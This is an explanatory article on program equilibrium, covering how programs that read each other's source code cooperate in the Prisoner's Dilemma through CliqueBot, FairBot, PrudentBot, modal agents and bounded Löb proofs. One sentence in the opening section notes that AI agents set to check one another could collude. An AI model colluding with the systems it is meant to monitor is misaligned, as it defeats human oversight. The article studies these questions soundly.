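# Proof, simulation, and learned prediction as ways AI agents model each other

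## What does it mean for one agent to model another before it acts?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its usual models, each player knows the rules and payoffs but cannot see the reasoning of the other player, the counterpart. When the players are computer programs, one can take the other's source code as input and search it, reason about it or run it before choosing an action. Researchers call the study of such games program equilibrium or open-source game theory.

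Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had internet software in mind, such as the proxies that bid for people on eBay. Later authors think mostly of AI systems. In episode *49* of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University describes these games as a fairly literal model of some future dealings between AI systems. For example, a charity that lets an AI system allocate its donations could publish the system's source code for others to inspect. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, suggest that this kind of access could make trust easier to establish. It could also build trust between agents that shouldn't cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that when developers set AI agents to check one another, cooperation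 between the agents is collusion.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work uses a single game in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 3. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the counterpart does: 3 instead of 2 if the counterpart cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the counterpart defects. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither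 player gains by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes that each player only has to know its own payoffs to reason this way. Because the game is played only once, there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport put forward an opposing argument, which Douglas Hofstadter later named superrationality. It holds that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision. The only possible results are then 2 each or 0 each, and a rational player should prefer 2. Many decision theorists reject this because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, set aside free will and backwards causation and replaced the people with computer programs, for which "reasons in the same way" can have an exact meaning.

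### Games between programs

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players collect the payoffs for that pair of actions. A program may use the code it receives in any way. Oesterheld gives the example of a legal but pointless program that cooperates if the fifth character of the other program's code is an "a". The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects.

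The notation A(B) means the action that program A outputs after reading program B. If one player submits A and the other submits B, they receive the payoffs for the action pair (A(B), B(A)). The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

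The dominance argument fails here because it compares a player's two actions while holding the counterpart's action fixed. A player who swaps program A for A′ also changes the text that B reads, and B may respond differently. This holds only if programs stay fixed once submitted. Human players who could read each other's intentions could still change their minds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why anyone should be expected to carry out an intention when ignoring it would give them a better outcome.

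Several people developed this setting independently. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered as his article was going to press. Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads. Ariel Rubinstein described the same setting in 1998, and Tennenholtz named program equilibrium and proved the first general theorem about it. McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all present essentially the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

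### CliqueBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if its counterpart's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Such a program can exist, although it seems to require endless copying. To compare the counterpart's code with its own, the program seems to need a complete copy of itself inside itself, and that copy would need another copy, and so on. Howard avoided this with a 37-line BASIC program made up of eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat those instructions word for word, and an END statement. The program checks the first half of the counterpart's code against the stored data, then checks the second half against the same data with the word DATA in front of each line, so it needs only one stored copy. Programmers call this technique quining.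 Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a programming language with built-in names for each player's program, so the comparison takes one line.

Here is how the three programs fare against each other, with the row program's payoff first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

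Two CliqueBots find that their text matches, cooperate, and earn 2 each. CliqueBot checks only whether the two programs' text matches, so if one player submits a different program, however ingenious, the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 0 if their program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

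Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot each play every other program once. With the payoffs above, each DefectBot scores 0 and each CliqueBot scores 8, from its four games against other CliqueBots. Access to source code adds a good equilibrium to the game but doesn't remove the bad one, since two players who both submit DefectBot are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note.

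If someone adds a comment to CliqueBot's code, the program runs as before, but its text no longer matches the original, so the two versions defect against each other and get 0 each. Howard saw this with extra spaces, which split a population of self-recognising programs into types that cooperate within a type but not across types, "although the differences between types are ...". In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld adds the case of two programmers who write the same rule in opposite order, one as "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text. Getting the texts to match is much harder when people write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, or when the programs do more than play one small game.

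As a partial fix, Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of each program could differ. A designer could also give the program a list of approved counterparts, but Barasz and colleagues object that all the reasoning about whom to trust would then have to happen in advance, outside the program.

Under the standard definitions, this fragility is not a defect, since a pair of CliqueBots is a Nash equilibrium. People want a program that responds to how its counterpart behaves, regardless of how the counterpart's code is written. Oesterheld concedes that this "robustness" is still an intuition, and recalls a game theorist at a conference who found it strange that nobody had turned it into a formal solution concept. But the intuition seems sound, because independent programmers could not rely on an arrangement that a stray space can destroy.

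### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Comparing texts can sustain many outcomes, even if it is brittle. Tennenholtz proved that in any game, with any number of players, a program equilibrium exists for every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. An outcome is "feasible" if the players can produce it by each choosing an action, possibly at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the guaranteed amount is 0, since a player who defects never gets less. The result is called a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds keeps players cooperating.

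The proof extends CliqueBot. Every player submits the same program, which stores the agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each player that holds it down to its guaranteed amount. If all the submitted texts match, each program plays its owner's part of the agreement. If one player's text differs, the others' programs punish that player in the same round.

The agreement need not be fair. Suppose the stored strategies have the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate with probability ½. The first player always loses 1 and gains 3 half the time, for an average of 0.5. The second always gains 3 and loses 1 half the time, for an average of 2.5. The first player may have reason to resent this arrangement, but it can't do better by leaving, because every other program it could submit earns at most 0. The theorem gives no reason to prefer 2 each to this outcome, or to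 0 each. Since the players must also agree on an exact text, they have to settle which outcome they want before they write any code, and the theorem doesn't cover how.

Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, credits Kalai and colleagues with a more general theorem in which the players can correlate their random choices. Correlation matters in many games, but it adds no new average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where each player's payoff is what it receives minus what it gives up.

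### Why running the counterpart never ends

The obvious way to fix CliqueBot's brittleness is to check what the counterpart does instead of comparing texts. A program can run the counterpart's code with its own code as the input, then copy the resulting action. This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and adding a comment to either bot's code doesn't change the result.

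Suppose two such programs, A and B, meet. To choose its action, A runs B on the input A. B first runs A on the input B, which starts another run of B, and so on. Each run waits for the next one to return an answer, so neither program halts. Howard described this infinite regress in 1988, and it occurs no matter how differently A and B are written.

Even if the programs cut the loop short, something else has to determine what they do, because there may not be exactly one consistent pair of actions. If each program copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and nothing in the code selects between them. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of actions is consistent.

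Howard considered a program that simulates its counterpart for at most N steps, copies the counterpart's action if the simulation finishes, and defects if it does not. Two such programs defect against each other, since neither can finish simulating, within N steps, a program that itself spends N steps simulating. Raising the limit for one of them does not help, because the program with the lower limit still runs out of time and defects, and the other copies that defection. Cooperating when time runs out would be worse, because any program that idled for N steps and then defected would receive a payoff of 3.

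One-sided simulation avoids the infinite regress that arises when two programs simulate each other. Howard imagined a program on a fast computer that always has time to work out what a program on a slow computer will do, and then makes the same move. The slow program earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so its author should make it cooperate. But this works only if the slow program doesn't try to simulate the fast one. Tennenholtz avoided the regress more drastically, with a language that has no loops and no instruction for running another player's program. Programs in this language can only compare their texts.

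### Three ways out, and how to compare them

An agent can model its counterpart by proof, simulation or learned prediction. An agent that uses proof searches for a formal proof of what its counterpart will do and acts on what it finds. FairBot, for example, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with it. An agent can also simulate its counterpart, using a random stopping rule so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. The ε-grounded FairBot in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its counterpart and copies the result. In learned prediction, the agent estimates its counterpart's behaviour from data, training or resemblance, and the estimate can be wrong.

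Proof and simulation are closely related, since a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does, as Duclaux and colleagues remark. Learned prediction lacks that certainty but can work without the source code. In practice, agents may often lack access to it. Duclaux and colleagues mention AI models that outsiders can query but not inspect, and agents that know little about each other except that they belong to the same model family.

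One of three standards for comparing ways of modelling another agent is expressiveness, the range of facts about a counterpart on which an agent can condition its action. CliqueBot can use only one fact, whether its counterpart's source code matches its own. It cannot express facts about behaviour, such as "cooperates with me" or "defects against DefectBot".

Exploitability is how much an agent can lose to a hostile counterpart. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates while its counterpart defects. CliqueBot and DefectBot pass this test, and CooperateBot fails it against every defector, losing 1 each time. For agents that randomise or guess, the size of the loss is more informative than a pass or a fail. A program that cooperates with DefectBot one time in twenty loses 0.05 on average, which its designer might accept in return for more cooperation with other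 agents.

The remaining standard is which other agents the agent ends up cooperating with. DefectBot cooperates with nobody, and CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Cooperating with more agents is not always better. Barasz and colleagues consider it a waste to cooperate with CooperateBot, because defecting against it earns 3 instead of 2.

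## How can an agent cooperate by proving what its counterpart will do?

An agent may be able to prove, without running its counterpart's code, that the code outputs "cooperate". If the agent ran the code instead, it would get no answer until the code finished. For example, a programmer can see, without running it, that a program that only doubles whole numbers will never print an odd one.

Barasz and colleagues worked out most of the theory at a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. Their agents can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. The same six people wrote a shorter version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), in which the agents consult an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof. The six use the oracle to keep the mathematics simple, and say the results also hold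 for agents that search only up to a sufficiently high limit.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal system for the whole numbers. It has a list of axioms, such as "no two numbers have the same successor", and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check whether a list is a proof, so it can find a proof of any provable statement by checking all possible lists in order of length. If a statement has no proof, the search never ends. PA is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is both.

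PA is about numbers, but a number can encode any text, including a program or a proof. Sentences about numbers can therefore express claims such as "this program outputs 'cooperate'" or "this statement has a proof in PA". Logicians write □φ for the sentence that φ has a proof in PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □φ from the claim "PA proves φ", which people make about PA from outside it. Because □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, it can appear as a line in one of PA's own proofs.

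Since PA is sound, one might expect it to prove □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") for every statement φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves this only when it also proves φ itself:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Suppose φ is "0 = 1". PA proves that 0 = 1 is false, so □φ → φ is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof", meaning that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. Levine notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* gives the general lesson that no system can assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

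Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ but doesn't prove φ. Then adding "φ is false" to PA's axioms creates no contradiction. The enlarged system proves that φ has no proof in PA, because by □φ → φ a proof would make φ true. It can also prove that if φ has no proof in PA, then the enlarged system is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that, so PA must prove φ.

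### FairBot

With PA as its formal system, FairBot follows this rule against a counterpart X:

> FairBot(X) = C if and only if PA proves X(FairBot) = C.

Here C stands for cooperation and D for defection. Quining lets FairBot's definition refer to FairBot itself, as it did for CliqueBot.

FairBot immediately finds a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. It finds no such proof for DefectBot and defects. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving that its counterpart will cooperate.

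Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. Barasz and colleagues give his proof for two programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, that different people might have written, so the proof doesn't require their text to match. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

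1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. FairBot₂ cooperates if A has a proof, and FairBot₁ cooperates if B has one. Both facts follow directly from the code.
2. PA proves (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can turn it into a proof of either half.
4. PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). This joins line 3 to line 2.
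5. PA proves A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Line 5 means that finite proofs of A and of B exist. FairBot₁ finds the proof of B, FairBot₂ finds the proof of A, and both cooperate. This argument doesn't require tracing how each program reasons about the other's reasoning.

Each FairBot earns 2. Neither player could do better by submitting a different program, since no program can earn 3 against an unexploitable opponent. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium, and unlike two CliqueBots, they stay in equilibrium when someone adds a comment to one of them or rewrites it in another language.

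The two FairBots can use different formal systems. One that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", because both systems contain everything the five lines require. But a FairBot with the second axiom is not safe, because the axiom is false. Suppose its counterpart cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA. The counterpart will never cooperate, but the FairBot can use its false axiom to prove that it will, so the FairBot cooperates and loses 1.

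### Why the circle ends in cooperation

Two programs that copy each other could both cooperate or both defect without contradiction. Barasz and colleagues attribute FairBot's cooperation to its "positive criterion for action", meaning that it cooperates only if it can prove its counterpart will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

The same argument fails for defection. Line 4 would have to become "if PA proves that both defect, then both defect". FairBot₁ defects only if there is no proof that FairBot₂ cooperates. A proof that FairBot₂ defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. So PA doesn't prove the new line 4, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

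Suppose we reverse the rule, so that each program defects if it can prove that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise. The same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", then show that both programs defect. Under either rule, it follows from Löb's theorem that both programs take the action that requires a proof.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, although it could defect and earn 3. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* remarks that "playing fair isn't playing to win". PrudentBot adds a second condition. It cooperates with X if and only if both of these hold:

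- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

The first condition prevents PrudentBot from being exploited, as it does for FairBot. The second rules out counterparts that cooperate even with DefectBot, such as CooperateBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns 3.

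FairBot should pass the second condition, since it defects against DefectBot. But it defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that a search for a proof in PA fails. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Since DefectBot provably defects, PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, and therefore that FairBot defects. In the discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a proposed alternative to PrudentBot fails because, without such an axiom, it can't establish that a fair counterpart would defect against a defector.

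PrudentBot was hard to find. In the forum post announcing their paper, Barasz and colleagues say that their best earlier candidate, Masquerade, didn't cooperate with the original FairBot, and that they found nothing better until two of them had written a program to compute the outcome of a match.

### Modal agents, and how to compute what they do

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent cooperates exactly when a particular formula holds. The formula can combine claims about what is provable, using words such as "and", "or" and "not". These claims can concern what the counterpart does against the agent itself or against certain simpler modal agents. The formula can refer to the counterpart's action only inside a claim about provability, so the agent can respond to a proof that its counterpart cooperates, but not directly to the fact that it does.

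An agent whose formula mentions no other agents has rank 0. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1, because its formula mentions DefectBot. An agent may refer only to agents of lower rank, which prevents circular definitions.

The formulas of two modal agents always determine exactly one pair of actions. One can find it without searching for proofs, by working through stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on:

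- "PA proves φ" holds at a stage if φ holds at every earlier stage.
- "PA+1 proves φ" holds at a stage if φ holds at every earlier stage except stage 0.
- The agent's real action is the one that eventually persists.

Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every provability claim is true there. This corresponds to the imaginary case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Stage 1 corresponds to the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. In reality all these systems are consistent, so only the persistent value counts. The value always settles because the formulas contain finitely many provability claims, and each can change only once, from true to false.

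When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate at stage 0, where everything is provable. At every later stage, both cooperate again because each has cooperated at all earlier stages. The table shows the method applied to three other matches.

| Action | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | 0 |
| DefectBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D | 0 |
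| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | 2 |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | 2 |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | 3 |
| CooperateBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | −1 |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at stage 0. It defects from stage 1 on because DefectBot did not cooperate at stage 0.

PrudentBot's match with FairBot depends on that first row. PrudentBot needs FairBot to cooperate with it at every earlier stage, which FairBot does. It also needs FairBot to defect against DefectBot at every earlier stage except stage 0, which PA+1 excludes. FairBot does this too, since it cooperates with DefectBot only at stage 0.

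CooperateBot always passes the first check, so PrudentBot's move depends on the second. At stage 1, the only earlier stage is stage 0, so the second check holds automatically. At stage 2, PrudentBot must also consider stage 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the check fails and PrudentBot defects from then on.

If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would cooperate with FairBot at stage 0 but defect from stage 1 onwards, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0. FairBot would cooperate at stages 0 and 1, then defect from stage 2 onwards because PrudentBot defected at stage 1. Each program would earn 0 instead of 2.

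The weaker PrudentBot also defects against every other modal agent, including its own copies. At stage 0, all claims of provability hold whoever the counterpart is, so a modal agent takes the same action against everyone. The two checks require the counterpart to cooperate with the weaker PrudentBot and defect against DefectBot at that stage, which no modal agent can do.

A stronger system for the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more counterparts. For example, the standard PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, because that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 1 as well as stage 0. With PA+2 for its second check, PrudentBot would ignore both stages and cooperate. Two PrudentBots can cooperate only if the system each uses for its second check proves that the other's first system is consistent. In the discussion under the announcement, LaVictoire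 therefore recommends PA for the first check and PA+N, with a large N, for the second, and sees no simple disadvantage.

LaVictoire and colleagues published a program that computes these outcomes efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns has since formalised the modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof.

### What modal agents can respond to

Modal agents respond only to their counterpart's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they take the same action against every counterpart. They prove that a modal agent always treats such programs alike, because its formula mentions only the counterpart's actions, which are the same for both.

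CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent. Suppose a second program has the same code as CliqueBot plus a comment, and it also cooperates only with CliqueBot's original text. The two programs take the same action against every counterpart, but CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against the program with the comment.

This restriction makes modal agents robust, but still lets them make distinctions that FairBot doesn't. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. Several definitions are equivalent to FairBot's, including one by James Payor in which the agent checks whether its counterpart would cooperate if there were a proof that the agent itself cooperates. But a reply gives a counterexample, an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its counterpart cooperates. This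 agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but takes one stage longer than FairBot to start defecting against DefectBot. PrudentBot ignores only stage 0, so it defects against this agent while cooperating with FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank-0 agent both achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. Suppose a rank-0 agent X achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA can also prove that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X too. X's formula uses no other information about its counterpart, so X cooperates with both. PrudentBot avoids this limitation by checking how its counterpart treats a third program.

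An agent can defect against CooperateBot without such a check if it gives up cooperation with FairBot. *Yet more modal combat* describes an agent that uses a weak proof system and a strong one. It cooperates exactly when the strong system proves that its counterpart cooperates and the weak system does not. When the weak system is PA and the strong one is PA+1, PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the agent defects against it. Against its own copy, the agent defects at stage 0 and cooperates from stage 1 onwards. The agent and FairBot end up defecting against each other.

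It isn't clear which program is at fault for that last result. A reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues defended similar rank-0 agents by pointing out that if FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and the right response would be to defect. FairBot can't rule out that its system is inconsistent, and it defects against agents that would defect in that case, which the reader thought was unfair. LaVictoire still felt strongly that a good decision procedure should reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. That seems right on practical grounds, because FairBot is about the simplest cooperative program anyone could submit.

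### Why no modal agent is best

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but Barasz and colleagues found no useful sense in which PrudentBot or any other modal agent is the best. No program can do best against every counterpart, because someone can always write a counterpart that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues hoped for a better result among modal agents, but found several obstacles.

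TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. An agent can therefore get TrollBot's cooperation only by letting DefectBot exploit it. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some opponent, a third modal agent exists that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

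A reader of the announcement added UnfairBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X defects against UnfairBot. No modal agent gets cooperation from both FairBot and UnfairBot. PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot, but a modal agent takes the same action against everyone at stage 0.

JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always take the same action. But a program that recognises FairBot's exact text could cooperate with FairBot and defect against everything else, including JustBot. JustBot would then cooperate and lose 1, while the other program earned 3. Modal agents have to treat FairBot and JustBot alike, so they cannot make the best response to both, which is to cooperate with FairBot and exploit JustBot in this way.

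For each number K, there is a version of WaitFairBot that defects at every stage up to and including K, then cooperates if its counterpart has cooperated at every stage from K on. CooperateBot gets 2 from it. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot misses out on cooperation with some version of WaitFairBot. For a large enough K, the agent has settled on defecting against DefectBot by stage K. WaitFairBot has behaved exactly like DefectBot up to that point, so the agent defects against it at stage K. WaitFairBot then never starts to cooperate, and both get 0.

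One reader worried that PrudentBot in effect defects against any sufficiently smarter agent. LaVictoire replied that a sophisticated program can still cooperate with simple ones if it acts on easy proofs as soon as it finds them. In his view, PrudentBot defects against programs that don't let it work out how they will respond.

Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents it is likely to meet, because a TrollBot or a JustBot is unlikely to appear by accident. They say they have no formal version of this argument. *Modal combat*, a reference article on these agents, still lists a good definition of "best" as an open problem.

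*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot paired with PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that the two players can't improve on it even by changing their programs together. They already earn 2 each, and no outcome gives both more. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium.

### Should an agent exploit CooperateBot?

The case for PrudentBot over FairBot depends on whether an agent should defect against CooperateBot. Some people prefer FairBot's choice to cooperate, since it rewards a counterpart that trusts it. LaVictoire and colleagues think this intuition comes from picturing CooperateBot as a person. Their deliberately silly counterexample is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate into something that would put that person in hospital, with a small risk of a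 wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to reciprocate by spreading it.

Barasz and colleagues argue more generally that the world doesn't come with labels for which things are agents. Anything that doesn't predict the agent's choice can play the part of CooperateBot or DefectBot. In their announcement, they warn against "making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall". They note an exception for someone who cares about the welfare of a trusting counterpart. That concern belongs in the payoffs, and the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

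That answers the moral objection, but some counterparts may respond to how an agent treats CooperateBot. A reader of the announcement described a series of programs with CooperateBot at level 0. Each higher-level program simulates how its counterpart would act against the program one level down, and copies that action. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the level-1 program cooperates with FairBot, and so does every program above it. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so PrudentBot and every program above level 0 defect against each other.

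With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot earns 1 more than FairBot against CooperateBot (3 instead of 2), and 2 less against each program higher up the ladder (0 instead of 2). If the two differ only against these counterparts, PrudentBot does better only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as the higher programs. LaVictoire accepted the example, but was content to defect against the whole ladder unless he expected the higher programs to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thinks of as occurring naturally. In nature, CooperateBots such as viruses and rocks may well outnumber the higher programs. It's less clear that they would be more common among programs that people write to deal with other programs, since it would be reasonable for those programs to judge a counterpart by how it treats programs that can't retaliate.

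Another reader of the post by LaVictoire raised an evolutionary objection to both programs. In a population of FairBots, a mutant CooperateBot has no disadvantage, since FairBots cooperate with it. Once CooperateBots are common, DefectBots can invade by exploiting them, and the population may end up in mutual defection. PrudentBots would punish the first CooperateBots, which would lose 1 in every match against them. But PrudentBots cooperate with FairBots, so a population of PrudentBots can drift into one of FairBots and then decline in the same way. A population of CliqueBots avoids this drift because it punishes every mutation, including harmless ones.

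Some people who share PrudentBot's aim have also criticised its test. In the discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a reader calls the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". An agent deciding whether to exploit its counterpart needs to know whether the counterpart would still cooperate if the agent defected, and the counterpart's behaviour towards DefectBot is only indirect evidence of that. The reader proposed an agent called SharkBot that would test for this directly. Another participant agreed that PrudentBot's use of DefectBot seems hacky, as does its assumption of exactly one extra level of trust in PA, but did not analyse SharkBot.

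## What changes when the search for a proof is limited?

FairBot's search never ends if there is no proof to find, so on a real computer it would never get as far as defecting against DefectBot. A program that has to act therefore needs a proof budget, the greatest length of proof that it searches through. DupocBot is FairBot with a proof budget. Its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and with a budget of k characters it follows this rule:

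> DupocBot(k) cooperates with X if some proof of at most k characters shows that X cooperates with DupocBot(k). Otherwise it defects.

Only finitely many texts have k characters or fewer, so DupocBot always stops. DupocBot is also unexploitable at every budget if its proof system is sound. It defects against everyone when its budget is very small, because even a proof that CooperateBot cooperates takes more than ten characters or so.

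### Why bounded FairBots seem bound to defect

Suppose DupocBot plays against a copy of itself. To cooperate, it must prove that the copy cooperates. The copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the original cooperates, and the original cooperates only if it finds a proof about the copy, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so it could not fit into k characters. If every proof had to follow the chain, both searches would run out and both programs would defect, like two copies of Howard's step-limited simulator.

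Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

According to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some mathematicians doubted that all the 2014 results about agents with unlimited proof searches would carry over to agents with finite ones. Barasz and colleagues had written that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. But Critch, in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, explains that this earlier work, by Pavel Pudlák, did not quite apply, because these agents often refer to the lengths of the proofs that other agents write about them. Most of the new work went into handling those references.

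### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch (2016) proved the missing theorem in a preprint, which became a journal article, Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. It concerns a statement p[k] about a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". In the form that Critch and colleagues use, it reads:

> Suppose the system proves, for every k above some threshold, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above some second threshold.

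The function f sets the allowed length of proof. It must be increasing and computable, and it must stay above a suitable multiple of the logarithm of k. The proof system must also meet four conditions:

- It can express any computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does.
- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- If a proof has k characters, the system can show that this proof is valid in at most e × k characters, where e is a fixed constant.

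A finite budget can be enough because the length of the proof grows only logarithmically with k. A general proof that covers every large k has some fixed length. Applying it to one particular k mostly means writing that number down, and a trillion takes only 13 digits. Each time the budget grows tenfold, the proof needs about one more digit wherever it mentions k, so for large k the proof is much shorter than the budget allows.

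DupocBot's cooperation with its copy now follows in a few steps:

1. Let p[k] be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy.
2. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k characters. DupocBot(k) checks every text of that length, so it finds the proof and cooperates. Then p[k] is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on DupocBot's code and works for every k, so the system can prove it.
4. By the bounded theorem, with f(k) = k, the system proves p[k] for every large enough k.
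5. The system is sound, so p[k] is true. Both programs cooperate and earn 2 each.

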